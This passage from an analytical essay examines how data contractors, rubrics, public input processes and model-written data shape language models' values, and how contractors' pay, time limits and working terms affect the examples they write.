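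To separate these influences, a developer would have to change one and hold the others fixed:

| Influence | How it reaches the model | A test that would isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| Contractors | Demonstrations and rankings | Same prompts and instructions, different contractors |
| Researchers | Instructions and answers to contractors' questions | Same contractors, different instructions |
| Customers | Prompts | Same contractors, prompts from other users |
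| Waitlist | Which customers had access | Prompts from a random sample of the public |
| Pretraining | Text the model learned from first | Same later training, different starting model |

The evidence from InstructGPT covers only part of this table. OpenAI also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two public collections of language tasks. Contractors preferred InstructGPT to a simpler baseline 73 percent of the time, but preferred the models trained on the public tasks to that baseline only 27 and 30 percent of the time. All these models started from GPT-3, so pretraining can't explain the difference. But InstructGPT had different prompts and answers and an extra stage of training, so the comparison doesn't show how much the contractors contributed.

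Another result suggests that some of what a model learns in pretraining remains after later training. When asked to be respectful, InstructGPT produced about 25 percent fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but it showed no significant improvement on two tests of social bias, such as stereotypes about men and women. Contractors could see a toxic answer and mark it down, but they could hardly notice a bias that appears only across hundreds of answers.

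The newer experiments fill in the last row and show that the content of the data can change a model. Bhatia and colleagues found the same general pattern in Llama and Qwen models, which had different pretraining, and Liu and colleagues found that the training method affected exaggeration more than the choice of model did. Both also showed that changing only the answers changes the model, but they used surveys to assign the answers or had a model write them. Testing the claim about contractors would require giving two groups of them the same instructions and training a model on each group's work, which neither study did. A company with 80 contractors could run this test by splitting them at random, or by region or profession, and training two small models.

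*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) found that fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject leaves strong biases in its internal activity, and that simple tools can identify the subject from those biases. This could help an outsider discover that a company had trained a model on, say, legal advice. It would be much harder to trace an attitude to one team in a dataset that covers thousands of subjects, and harder still to tell the team's own views from its instructions.

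### Did contractors' English give ChatGPT the word "delve"?

The best-known claim about contractors' influence is about the word "delve", which ChatGPT used far more often than most people do. In *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, a Guardian column, Hern (2024) suggested that the model learned the word from examples supplied by workers in Africa. He wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States.

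This should be an easy case, because words are easier to count than values. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), Tom Juzek and Zina Ward looked for 21 words like "delve" in samples of different national varieties of English and found no variety in which they were especially common. Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, checked "delve into" in a much larger collection of online news. The phrase was most common in places such as Malaysia, Hong Kong and India, while Nigeria and Ghana weren't near the top.

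Neither check is conclusive. The samples of national varieties contain about a million words each, and "delve into" appeared only about 1.5 times per million words in the news collection before 2023. Even if Nigerians used it three times as often, a million words would contain only four or five examples. News also differs from the business English Hern had in mind, and some of the recent articles may themselves contain text from ChatGPT. Still, Hern's explanation needs positive evidence, and the corpora don't provide it.

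There is better evidence that some part of post-training is responsible. Juzek and Ward compared two versions of Meta's Llama 2, one with only pretraining and one that also had fine-tuning and human feedback. They gave both versions scientific abstracts written by people and ChatGPT's rewrites of the same abstracts, then measured how predictable the words were to each version. For the pretrained version, the two kinds of text were about equally predictable (1.62 and 1.63, where lower means more predictable). For the other version, ChatGPT's text was clearly more predictable, at 0.89 against 1.05 for the human text. However, other features of the text could explain the difference, and results from Llama may not hold for ChatGPT.

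Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, then tested whether people like these words. They recruited 400 people, 90 percent of them from Africa and the rest from Southeast Asia, to choose between pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair contained more of the words that a newer Llama model overuses. The researchers excluded nearly half the participants, mainly for failing attention checks. The remaining participants chose the abstract with more of those words 52.4 percent of the time.

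By the formula for preference training, a preference this slight would multiply the odds by about 1.6 at β = 0.2, and by about 120 at β = 0.02. So a barely noticeable preference could become a conspicuous pattern in the model's output, but only if the penalty were very weak. The results for "nuanced" also fit this explanation badly. The word showed the largest increase of all, appearing more than 80 times as often in Llama's trained version as in its pretrained one, yet when the wordier abstract contained it, participants chose that abstract only 46.6 percent of the time. They may have already learned to associate the word with chatbots, as Juzek and Ward suggest.

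The experiment had no British or American participants for comparison, so it can't show that African English contributes to the preference. An earlier test with 201 people from India found no significant overall preference for such words. Juzek and Ward mention other possible explanations, including the workers' youth. Another is that people judging unfamiliar text in a hurry can take an impressive word as a sign of quality. Human feedback probably contributes to the overuse, but nobody has shown that the contractors' dialect is part of the cause.

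Ugwuanyi points out that the claim harms Nigerian writers who learned "delve" at school, because readers now take their ordinary English for a machine's. American English attracts much less suspicion, although it is a plausible influence too. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counts American and British spellings and vocabulary in six pretraining collections and 21 post-training datasets. Research on "delve" would also benefit from examining data from both stages instead of starting from a guess about the contractors.

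### Rubrics, principles and text written by models

The people who write demonstrations are no longer always the ones whose judgement matters most. Even in InstructGPT's last training stage, a reward model scored the answers to 31,000 prompts for which contractors had written and ranked nothing. In newer methods, people contribute even earlier, by writing a rule that a model then applies many times.

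In rubric-based training, the chatbot writes several drafts and a grader, usually another model, scores each one. Take the earlier rubric for the pupil's history, with five points for naming sources, three for clear language and minus eight for disclosing the mother's drinking. Suppose the chatbot writes eight drafts that all meet the first two criteria, but two of them mention the drinking. Six drafts score 8 and two score 0. GRPO turns these scores into pushes of different strengths:

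push = (score − average score) / standard deviation.

The average score is 6 and the standard deviation is about 3.5, so drafts without the drinking get a push of +0.6 and drafts with it get −1.7. Training on these makes the model more likely to leave the drinking out. Once all eight drafts leave it out, they score the same and each push is zero.

A rubric gives one person's judgement unusual influence. If the developer rescales the scores to run from 0 to 1, a draft that leaves out the drinking scores a full point more than one that mentions it. With the same penalty of β = 0.2 as before, this would multiply the odds of leaving out the drinking by about 148, compared with 69 for the 70 percent majority. A single contractor with a firm rule can therefore produce a larger difference in reward than a divided group does. Her own wording has no direct effect. The chatbot may find a tactful phrase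 she never thought of, but it earns nothing for tact if she forgot to ask for it.

When developers train a model from written principles, contractors don't judge individual answers. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using a principle, and developers fine-tune it on the rewritten versions. Its comparisons of answers also help to train the reward model. Human judgement enters mainly through the people who write and choose the principles, but the model still has to apply them. Whether it treats naming the sister's boyfriend as a breach of privacy depends on its earlier training, which may have included many contractors' ideas of what is private.

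Text written by one model can pass human choices on to another in the same way. WildChat's answers came from OpenAI's GPT-3.5, which tended to reply neutrally or refuse. Bhatia and colleagues think this is probably why models trained on WildChat became neutral too. If so, a developer who trains a model on the dataset gives it a tendency that OpenAI's staff and contractors helped create, without having hired them or read their guidelines.

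A model can pick up a slant from another model's text even when that text isn't about values. Liu and colleagues had models with opposite slants answer 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary tests of maths, general knowledge and common sense. They then trained smaller models on the answers from these "teacher" models. In every combination they tried, the smaller model whose teacher favoured a group agreed with that group more than the smaller model whose teacher had the opposite slant. The teachers had strong slants by design, so mild ones might transfer less. But someone auditing only the training text would find nothing wrong with answers to maths questions.

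AI companies don't publish what share of training data still comes from contractors' demonstrations in 2026. By number of words it is probably small, since a model can write more in an hour than a team of contractors can in a month. The demand for rubrics and the DeepMind team's description of filtering "rollouts", or model-written answers, out of fine-tuning data also suggest a small share.

Some contractors still write demonstrations, though. Katya's project for Mercor asked for ideal responses as well as checklists, and a contractor's answer to a "stumper" may be the only good example available.

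## What could justify letting contractors' judgement set the norm

If a contractor writes the only good answer to a difficult question, the model may learn her values along with her facts. The company could defend this by arguing that she was only applying its policy, that she knows something it doesn't, or that she speaks for the public. Coyne calls these roles *extension*, *evidence* and *authority*, and points out that companies rarely make clear which one they mean. Each requires a different kind of project, so a company has to choose its defence before it collects the data.

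### Extension, evidence and authority

Under extension, a contractor stands in for company staff who don't have time to answer every question. If she thinks the sister who is claiming too much housing benefit deserves a warning, but the company would rather mention the benefit office first, she should write the company's answer. If she writes her own instead, the company has no reason to keep it.

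If the contractor's judgement is evidence, it gives the company a reason to change its mind. She may know a fact, such as how much the sister would have to repay, or what other people think, such as whether most users would find an answer cold.

If the justification is authority, a contractor's judgement counts because of whom she represents, whether or not it is correct. Coyne thinks a lone contractor lacks this authority. A randomly chosen group that resembles the population might have it if the company agrees to follow the group's decisions.

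Applied to the sister's case, his recommendations look like this:

| Role | Whom to select | What to ask | How to check the answers | How to combine them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People likely to judge as the company would | Which answer fits our policy? | Gold answers, or agreement between contractors | Usually one label, with dissent treated as noise |
| Evidence about facts | People who know the subject | Is this right about benefit law? | Agreement between contractors | Usually one label |
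| Evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know what others think | Would most people find this cold? | Neither gold answers nor agreement | Keep the percentages |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Should the chatbot suggest a warning? | Neither gold answers nor agreement | Whatever is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Extension and authority always conflict, because a company that drops people for disagreeing with it can't claim that those who remain speak for the public. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because a contractor who guesses what the company thinks tells it nothing new. They are compatible when the company's policy is simply to get the facts right or follow public opinion, because it can then select people for what they know.

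Evidence and authority are easier to combine. Coyne borrows a comparison from the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because courts pick jurors at random.

InstructGPT was mostly an extension project, because OpenAI screened its contractors for agreement with the researchers. Coyne classes Anthropic's 2022 dataset as evidence, because its workers could interpret "harmful" for themselves. However, he thinks the Slack channel for hard cases diluted their judgement with the researchers' own.

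Unclear instructions can mix the roles without anyone intending it. Suppose three contractors read that an answer should be "helpful, truthful and harmless". One guesses what the company wants, another thinks about what most people would say, and the third follows her conscience. If two prefer the private warning, the project records a two-to-one majority, but the three were answering different questions. Coyne suspects this explains some of the low agreement rates in published work. A company could test this by giving several groups the same comparisons and asking each group a different question from the table.

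Coyne recommends that a company collect judgements about tone, facts and politics separately, from different people with different instructions. Someone still has to decide how much each judgement counts. He suggests asking whether that decision, too, calls for extension, evidence or authority, which is consistent but gives the company little help in making it.

### Which role suits which question

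Coyne places questions of style under extension. There is no objectively correct answer to whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, and he thinks the company may choose because it owns the product. That seems right for a chatbot that recommends restaurants. But if a man writes that he sometimes wishes he wouldn't wake up, a brisk reply might end the conversation. A company doesn't learn what would keep him talking by owning the chatbot, so it needs evidence from people whose job is to have such conversations.

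He leaves factual accuracy to evidence, which is the safest of his assignments. One of his reasons is that designers know no more than annotators about, say, the correct dose of a drug. This is true if the annotator is a pharmacist, but not if she is a generalist who has three minutes to search the web. Questions that look factual can also involve a choice about what to mention, as when a patient asks what her scan means.

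For offensiveness, Coyne recommends evidence about public opinion, because he thinks offensiveness is just a matter of what some community finds offensive. A survey can measure this, but the result doesn't settle what the chatbot should do. If 60 percent of people in a country are offended by a story in which two men marry, the company could still decide to let its chatbot write the story. The company also has to choose which community to survey, since most people may find a joke about deaf people harmless while most deaf people don't.

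Coyne places political controversies under authority. His example is whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or decline to answer. He accepts that the question has a factual answer, but thinks refusing to give it raises questions of democratic legitimacy. The example seems badly chosen, because if a representative sample voted for refusal, the chatbot would withhold a certified result from everyone who asked. Authority makes more sense for questions on which people disagree even when they agree on the facts, such as whether a chatbot should give an opinion on abortion when asked.

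The question about the sister involves several roles at once. What she would have to repay is a fact, and the sympathetic opening is partly a matter of style, but reasonable people persistently disagree about whether she deserves a warning. If no independent standard settles such a question, Coyne allows extension or authority but not evidence. But persistent disagreement doesn't show that a question has no right answer, since people disagreed about slavery for centuries even though one side was right.

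### Are some people better judges of right and wrong?

Technical expertise is easier to establish than moral expertise. A welfare adviser may know whether coming forward usually reduces a penalty, and past cases will show whether she is right. This knowledge improves her advice, but an equally knowledgeable colleague could disagree with her about what one sister owes another. To treat contractors' judgements as evidence on that moral question, a company would need contractors whose moral views are more likely to be right than other people's.

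In *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951), John Rawls describes "competent judges" who have ordinary intelligence and know what a reasonably informed person knows about the world. They look for reasons on both sides, try to be aware of their own prejudices, and can imagine what is at stake for people whose interests they don't share. A contractor could have all these qualities, but so could someone in another job, such as a bus driver.

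Rawls was stricter about the circumstances in which they judge. The judge must have looked into the facts and feel sure of her verdict, and she mustn't stand to gain or lose by it. She must also reach it without consciously applying a principle, because Rawls wanted to use such verdicts to test principles. A contractor who follows guidelines and could lose her place on the project over an unpopular answer doesn't meet these conditions. Anthropic's 2022 workers came closer to meeting them, and Rawls's account gives some support to Anthropic's decision to discard their least confident choices.

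He also insisted that reaching particular verdicts does not make anyone competent. OpenAI's screening for InstructGPT, by contrast, favoured applicants whose answers matched the researchers'.

Peter Singer made a more direct case for expertise in *Moral Experts* (1972). He argued that someone who understands moral concepts, knows the arguments and has plenty of time to gather information and think should reach a sound conclusion more often than someone without these advantages. This is hard to deny as a general tendency, but it makes expertise depend partly on having time, so a philosopher with six minutes per answer has lost much of what made her an expert. Singer's argument fits Katya's work better, since she spent several hours on each task.

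Some philosophers object to relying on *moral testimony*, or adopting a moral view because somebody else holds it. In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology*, Alison Hills (2009) argues that someone who does this may hold a true belief without understanding why it is true. A user who warns her sister only because a chatbot suggested it would be in that position. A contractor can reduce the problem by including reasons the user can weigh for herself, such as the chance that coming forward will count in the sister's favour.

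Moral disagreement is a bigger difficulty for an AI company. We can check a weather forecaster against the weather, but Sarah McGrath (2008) argues in *Moral Disagreement and Moral Expertise* that we have no comparable check on a supposed expert when a moral question is controversial. A company that tests applicants for good moral verdicts may therefore only be testing whether they agree with its staff. It can still test for related skills. If one applicant notices that the sister's children could lose their home and another misses it, a reviewer can see the difference without having a view on what the user should do.

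Studies of professional ethicists give little reason to defer to their verdicts. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman gave philosophers and other people pairs of moral dilemmas in varying order. The order shouldn't matter, but it shifted the judgements of philosophers, including specialists in ethics, about as much as everyone else's. In a 2015 follow-up, the effect persisted even when they encouraged philosophers to reflect before answering.

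Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust (2014) compared the conduct of 198 ethics professors with that of other philosophers and professors in other departments, on matters such as voting, giving to charity, eating meat and answering students' emails. The ethicists held stricter views on some of these matters, but they didn't clearly behave better on any of them. This is weaker evidence about their judgement than the order effects are, because people can judge correctly what is right and still not do it.

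None of these studies tested people writing answers for a chatbot, but they suggest that a company would do better to pay ethicists to give arguments and point out overlooked considerations than to give verdicts. It should also show the ethicists the cases in random order.

### What a majority can add

A group may be reliable even if none of its members is an expert. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet worked out when this happens. Suppose a question has a right answer, and each of n judges, where n is odd, finds it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that the majority is right is

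P = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k = (n + 1)/2 to n.

If 41 judges are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right about 90 percent of the time. If each is right only 45 percent of the time, the majority is right about 26 percent of the time, which is much worse than any single judge.

A company can't easily find out whether its contractors are right more than half the time, because it has no answer key for moral questions. On some subjects they could well be right less than half the time. If hardly anyone in the pool has ever claimed a benefit, they may share a mistaken idea of why claimants cheat, and adding more contractors like them would make the wrong answer more likely to win.

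Independence is also hard to achieve. Suppose the 41 contractors work under five team leads and always follow their lead's opinion. The vote then has in effect only five judges, and if each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 68 percent of the time. If everyone copies the same worked example, the vote is no more reliable than that example. Measures that make a small team consistent, such as a shared chat room, therefore weaken any claim to the wisdom of the crowd.

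The theorem doesn't help when only one person writes a demonstration. If she is right 60 percent of the time, so are her demonstrations, however many colleagues she has. Training can combine demonstrations to some extent. If 41 people answer similar questions about relatives who cheat, a model that tends to give the most common answer comes close to taking a vote. But this requires many answers to similar questions, and InstructGPT's training data included only about 40 demonstrations that answered requests for a moral judgement.

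### Why contractors don't represent the public

Contractors need some standing for their judgement to have authority, though they don't need to be right. Being paid doesn't take away that standing, since jurors and members of parliament are paid too. But a contractor can lose her project if her answers displease the client, whereas a juror can't lose her seat for voting against the judge's wishes.

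Recruitment is another obstacle. Vendors choose people for their credentials and test scores from among those who want the work, so the pool doesn't resemble the population. Nobody outside the company has agreed that these people should decide anything, and the workers usually haven't been told that they are deciding on the public's behalf. Broader datasets such as PRISM and Community Alignment solve part of the recruitment problem, but a company that collects people's preferences isn't thereby committed to following them.

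Coyne considers the objection that contractors can never have authority over the company that set up the project. He replies that governments create independent agencies, some of which supervise the government itself, and that an AI company could likewise set the rules and then not interfere. The company could do this only if it gave up the power to overrule the result, and most data projects exist to give the company what it asked for.

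### Asking the public for principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao et al., 2024) describes an experiment that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, first published in 2023. They asked 1,002 American adults what rules a chatbot should follow. The sample matched the population by age, gender, income and region but excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.

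Participants cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals and on 21 that the researchers had written to get them started. The researchers then removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals they considered irrelevant or offensive, which left 275 statements. One proposal they removed was "The AI should report illegal activity", on the grounds that the model couldn't do this. The technical objection is reasonable, but a chatbot that can send email might itself be able to report the sister, and it would be useful to know what the public thinks of that.

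Software sorted the participants into two groups with different voting patterns, one nearly twice as large as the other. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying its estimated approval rates:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

Statements needed a score above about 0.72 to be kept. Two statements can each have the support of about 86 percent of all participants and still score differently. A statement supported by 86 percent of each group scores 0.74 and is kept, while one supported by 95 percent of the larger group and 70 percent of the smaller scores 0.67 and is dropped.

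*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The scoring offers some protection, since the smaller group could block a statement, but only for groups that the software detects. If deaf participants, for instance, were a small part of both groups, their objections would barely affect either approval rate. The score also depends on the number of groups. A statement with 90 percent support in every group scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.66 with four.

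The public's list overlapped with Anthropic's by roughly half. It put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people, and tended to describe good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. Huang and colleagues trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same. The models did about equally well on tests of maths and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful. On a test of stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. The paper labels the same scores "harmlessness" in one place and "harmfulness" in another, so it isn't clear which model did slightly better on harm.

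Although a representative sample of the public had helped write the model's rules, its answers to opinion polls were less like the public's than those of a model that followed a company's rules. The gap was 2 to 3 percentage points for every political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public wanted an impartial chatbot, so the model more often declined to give an opinion.

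Contractors still had a say, because both models learned helpfulness from the same human feedback and the people who compared the finished models came from the vendor Surge AI. The researchers also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. For example, someone who voted for both honesty and kindness couldn't say which should come first when a user asks about her sister.

### OpenAI's survey and its crowd-written rubrics

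OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a survey of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. Participants ranked four possible answers to each of 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects and explained their choices. A reasoning model ranked the same answers according to OpenAI's Model Spec. The participants, who never read the Spec, agreed with the model's rankings about 80 percent of the time.

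That figure partly measures how GPT-5 interprets a vague document. OpenAI acknowledges that earlier training on human preferences probably influenced that interpretation. Contractors presumably supplied some of those preferences, so people may have been agreeing with the contractors as well as with the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals and reviewed them internally, accepting some, deferring others and setting others aside. The proposals it didn't adopt included allowing tailored political content and erotica for consenting adults, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a short item on a small news site.

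OpenAI has a good argument for keeping the final decision. Someone who ranks answers to one political prompt is unlikely to consider what would happen if a campaign sent a million of them. But because OpenAI kept that decision, the survey was evidence about public opinion and gave participants no authority in Coyne's sense. OpenAI also admits that it never asked them whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

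A later project, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), used the same survey to produce rubrics. It released about 15,000 criteria that participants had rated or written for 986 prompts. One prompt is about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal. Under one criterion, the chatbot should avoid religious commentary unless the user asks for it, while under another it should include relevant Islamic context. Both criteria are in the full dataset, but neither is in a shorter version, which contains up to four highly rated and compatible criteria per prompt. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

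The rubrics were tested on 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. They predicted which of two answers a person would prefer a little over 60 percent of the time, and matched the group's combined ranking on about 75 percent of pairs. A company that used the rubrics for training could say with some justification that it was following the group, even though the rubrics get more than a third of individual choices wrong.

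### The case for company discretion

A company can argue that it doesn't need a mandate from anyone because it built the product and its name is on every answer, just as a newspaper chooses its editorial line without polling the public. Coyne accepts that ownership and reputation give a company some claim to decide, mainly about style. That claim gets weaker when an answer affects people who have no dealings with the company, such as the sister, who could lose her home over the chatbot's advice.

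Another argument is that a user who asks the same question twice should get similar advice, which is harder to arrange if hundreds of contractors each follow their own conscience. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* presents the Spec as a shared framework for training, evaluation and governance that outsiders can criticise. Consistency is a good reason to have one set of rules, but it doesn't show that company staff should write them, because the public's list of principles would have served just as well.

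Extension also keeps responsibility with the company, which has to answer for the result if contractors only apply its policy. Coyne thinks extension may be desirable for that reason, though it works only if, when something goes wrong, the company doesn't describe the same contractors as independent experts or the voice of the public.

Finally, users who dislike a chatbot's values can adjust it or choose another. OpenAI's *Intellectual freedom by design* (2025) says ChatGPT should be adaptable so that people can make it their own, and its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) lists customizability among the company's commitments. This is an advantage over a single public standard that everyone has to live with. But many people never change a setting, and OpenAI's report on its survey calls a model's defaults powerful.

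Switching to a competitor may not help much either. Several AI companies buy from the same vendors. The 21 models that researchers compared with the five-country survey gave almost entirely secular answers, so a religious user could try them all without finding what she wanted.

### The case for pluralism

In Huang and colleagues' summary, Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argues that developers should look for principles that people widely regard as fair, rather than for the true moral theory to program into machines. They should choose these principles through a process that gives no party an arbitrary advantage. People might then accept the result even if they disagree with some of the principles.

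This avoids having to find moral experts, but agreement on principles doesn't guarantee agreement on what to do. Participants in Anthropic's experiment mostly agreed on statements such as "AI should be respectful", but someone who wants to warn the sister and someone who wants to report her could both vote for that statement.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, 2024) argues that a varied group also makes fewer mistakes. People in different social positions notice different things, and blind spots often become visible only when someone compares several points of view. The paper's best example is primatology, where researchers long explained social hierarchies mainly through the behaviour of males. The bias became apparent when more women entered the field.

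They want developers to recruit from a wider range of backgrounds and to let diverse panels write the guidelines. They also want contractors to discuss and revise their judgements, and they want reward models that preserve disagreement. More unusually, they suggest asking some contractors to judge from a liberal standpoint and others from a conservative one, so that each side checks the other.

Asking contractors to play conservatives might expose one-sided answers, but they may produce caricatures. Hiring conservatives and asking for their own views would be safer.

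González Barman and colleagues acknowledge that a pool including every outlook would include racist and sexist ones. They suggest the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an outer limit because many countries already accept it, at least on paper. The declaration would rule out an answer that denigrates single mothers but allow all three answers about the sister. They also worry that a more varied pool may know less about a given subject, and propose giving more weight to people with relevant expertise. But whoever sets those weights could easily bring back the narrow group that the reform was meant to widen.

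Their argument also covers two aims, which Coyne distinguishes by the group each one needs. To notice harms, a company needs a varied group, so it should make sure to include several deaf people when it tests jokes about deafness. A group that speaks for the public should instead match the public's actual proportions, and a random sample of 40 might contain nobody who is deaf. A company could simply recruit both groups.

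### Himmelreich's objections to democratising AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2023), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, argues against involving more people in more decisions about AI. He doubts that AI development needs the kind of legitimacy that only public participation could provide. A private company that writes advice doesn't make laws, and nobody has to follow what a chatbot suggests. This is persuasive for recipes and cover letters, but less so if a welfare office uses the same model to decide whom to investigate, because the people it investigates can't ignore the result.

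He also thinks broad participation would duplicate existing institutions, such as legislatures and regulators. They can forbid a chatbot to help with fraud, but they are unlikely to make rules about whether it should mention the sister's children, and most people probably wouldn't want them to. Somebody has to decide such things, and a public panel could do so without a new law.

Participation takes time and other resources, and Himmelreich argues that this creates injustices of its own. The burden depends on the method. Anthropic's participants cast fewer than 40 votes each on average, which is little work, while a citizens' assembly can take several weekends and so tends to favour people with free weekends. Payment and childcare would help others take part.

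In OpenAI's survey, people ranked answers without weighing trade-offs between principles, which gives some support to his worry that participants will overlook important moral problems. More time and expert briefings might correct this, at a higher cost, but the experts would also influence the outcome by choosing what to include.

Himmelreich accepts that AI can cause injustice but thinks wider participation is the wrong remedy. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic. In the sister's case, a welfare agency that answers to elected politicians could publish guidance on how chatbots should explain reporting and repayment. An AI company would then need such guidance for every country where it has users, and some of those countries' governments would want chatbots to encourage people to report their relatives.

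## What the writers are owed, and how their working terms affect the text

Even if a welfare agency told AI companies what chatbots should say about benefit fraud, someone would still have to write the training examples. The writer's working terms could be unfair to her, and they could also affect what she writes. If she is paid for only five minutes of work on an example, she probably won't spend longer considering what happens to the sister's children.

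Unfair treatment of writers and harm to the text don't always go together. A contractor who never learns her client's name might write the same thing she would have written had she known it, while one who happily accepts a tight deadline might write something worse because of it. Researchers know far more about writers' working terms than about how those terms affect the text.

### Unpaid hours and pay by the task

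The most detailed figures on American workers come from AWU-CWA and TechEquity's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a joint study by a union at Google's parent company and an advocacy group. The two groups surveyed 160 data workers between April and July 2025 and interviewed 15 of them. The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week. Two-thirds also spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and about a quarter spent more than eight. Only 30 percent were paid for that time.

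Unpaid waiting lowers real pay. Someone who earns $15 an hour for 29 hours and waits another eight without pay makes $435 for 37 hours, or $11.76 an hour. Even three hours of waiting lower the rate to $13.59, just below the $13.75 that one respondent gave as Missouri's minimum wage, though the law may or may not count the waiting as work. Of the 22 respondents who had calculated their own real pay, 16 believed it had fallen below the minimum wage for some period.

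The survey has clear limits. The organisers shared it on social media and through worker networks, so people with grievances were probably more likely to answer. Only about a fifth of respondents were independent contractors, and many rated search results for Google, which is very different from a radiologist's work for Mercor. AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that 87 percent "regularly" get tasks without adequate training, but that figure includes people who get them once a month or less. The share who get them every week is 46 percent, which is still bad.

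AI companies and vendors say they pay properly. Anthropic told AFP (2025) that it requires at least $16 an hour for data labellers, OpenAI said it has strict rules on fair compensation, and Scale AI said it had paid workers for all completed tasks. All three statements could be true of someone who spends eight hours a week waiting for work without pay, because waiting doesn't count as a completed task.

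As on Victoria's project, unpaid waiting affects who stays to write. Pay by the task affects how long they think. Suppose a contractor gets a fixed fee for each answer a reviewer accepts. She can write something acceptable about the sister in 20 minutes, or take 30 minutes to check the benefit rules and consider the children. The careful answer pays at least as well per hour only if

p(careful) / 30 ≥ p(quick) / 20,

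where p is the chance that the reviewer accepts it. If quick answers pass 60 percent of the time, careful ones must pass 90 percent of the time. If quick answers pass more than two-thirds of the time, care can never pay for itself. In the earlier example, the reviewer could have accepted any of three quite different answers, so the contractor who thought hardest about which was right would have earned the least per hour. Plenty of people would do it anyway, but they would be paying for the company's quality out of their own wages.

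### Time limits and bonuses

About 69 percent of the workers in the survey had an estimated time for each task, and more than half of those said it was often too short for accurate work. A Telus worker had five minutes to decide whether a YouTube video broke the rules, even if the video ran for three hours, and he wasn't paid for any time beyond the five minutes.

A former Outlier worker described a project in which contractors had two hours to make a model fail and earned nothing if it didn't. These terms give them a reason to look for the easiest failure instead of the most important one. A contrived riddle might break the model in ten minutes, while a realistic question from a frightened patient might take three hours to get right. Any company that pays only for prompts that stump the model risks collecting mostly riddles and few realistic questions.

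Bonuses can shorten the time further. In Reuters' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*, Thomas Le Bonniec, a sociologist who studied Outlier for two years at the Paris research group DiPLab, says, based on interviews with workers, that Outlier offered them $100 to $200 for completing 200 tasks in 24 hours. That leaves about seven minutes per task without any sleep, and less than five with eight hours of sleep. Nobody has published the answers people wrote on such a day, so we don't know how much worse they were, if at all.

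Researchers have tested the effects of pay on simpler work. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"*, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2009) found that paying Mechanical Turk workers more per task made them do more tasks but not do them better. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Chien-Ju Ho and colleagues (2015) found that bonuses for quality helped on some tasks, provided that extra effort produced noticeably better results. Such bonuses suit ethical answers poorly because a reviewer has no answer key and may not notice the extra effort.

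Psychologists have also tested moral judgement under time pressure, with mixed results. Renata Suter and Ralph Hertwig's *Time and Moral Judgment* (2011) found that people who had only seconds to respond to the hardest dilemmas were less willing to sacrifice one person to save several. But Bence Bago and Wim De Neys's *The Intuitive Greater Good* (2019) found that most people who chose to save the larger number after reflection had already made that choice under time pressure. A contractor with five minutes and a guideline is in a different position from the participants in either study. She seems more likely to copy the worked example than to switch moral theories, but nobody has measured this.

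### Pasting in a chatbot's answer

The best-measured shortcut is to let a model do the writing. The contractors who Cox says lost their jobs for this had broken a rule, but managers can also push workers to rely on a model. AWU-CWA and TechEquity quote Andrew Lauzon, a union member who rated Google's AI for the vendor GlobalLogic. He said managers told raters who didn't know something to "just ask Gemini" instead of spending an hour on research, which would mean using Google's own model to check its AI.

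In *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (2023), Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues asked crowdworkers to summarise texts and estimated that about 30 percent used a chatbot. Asking workers not to use one, and making it harder to copy and paste, cut the share by about half. The summaries written with a chatbot were good but resembled one another, while workers asked not to use one left out more of the essential information. Chatbots have improved greatly since, and no comparable estimate exists for the expert contractors of 2026.

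Even a modest share of text pasted from a chatbot can greatly reduce the variety of judgement in a dataset. If 100 contractors write equal amounts, the effective number of writers is 100. If each contractor instead pastes 30 percent of their answers from the same chatbot, and the chatbot is counted as one more writer, the sum of squared shares is 0.3² + 100 × 0.007², or about 0.095. The effective number of writers then falls to about 11, although the company still lists 100 contractors.

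If the time limit makes it impossible to do honest work at the advertised rate, whoever set the limit shares the blame for pasted answers.

### Contractor status and sudden endings

In the United States, independent contractors lack an employee's right to a minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation. Vendors say that contractors can, in return, choose when and how much to work. Several lawsuits concern whether these workers are really independent contractors.

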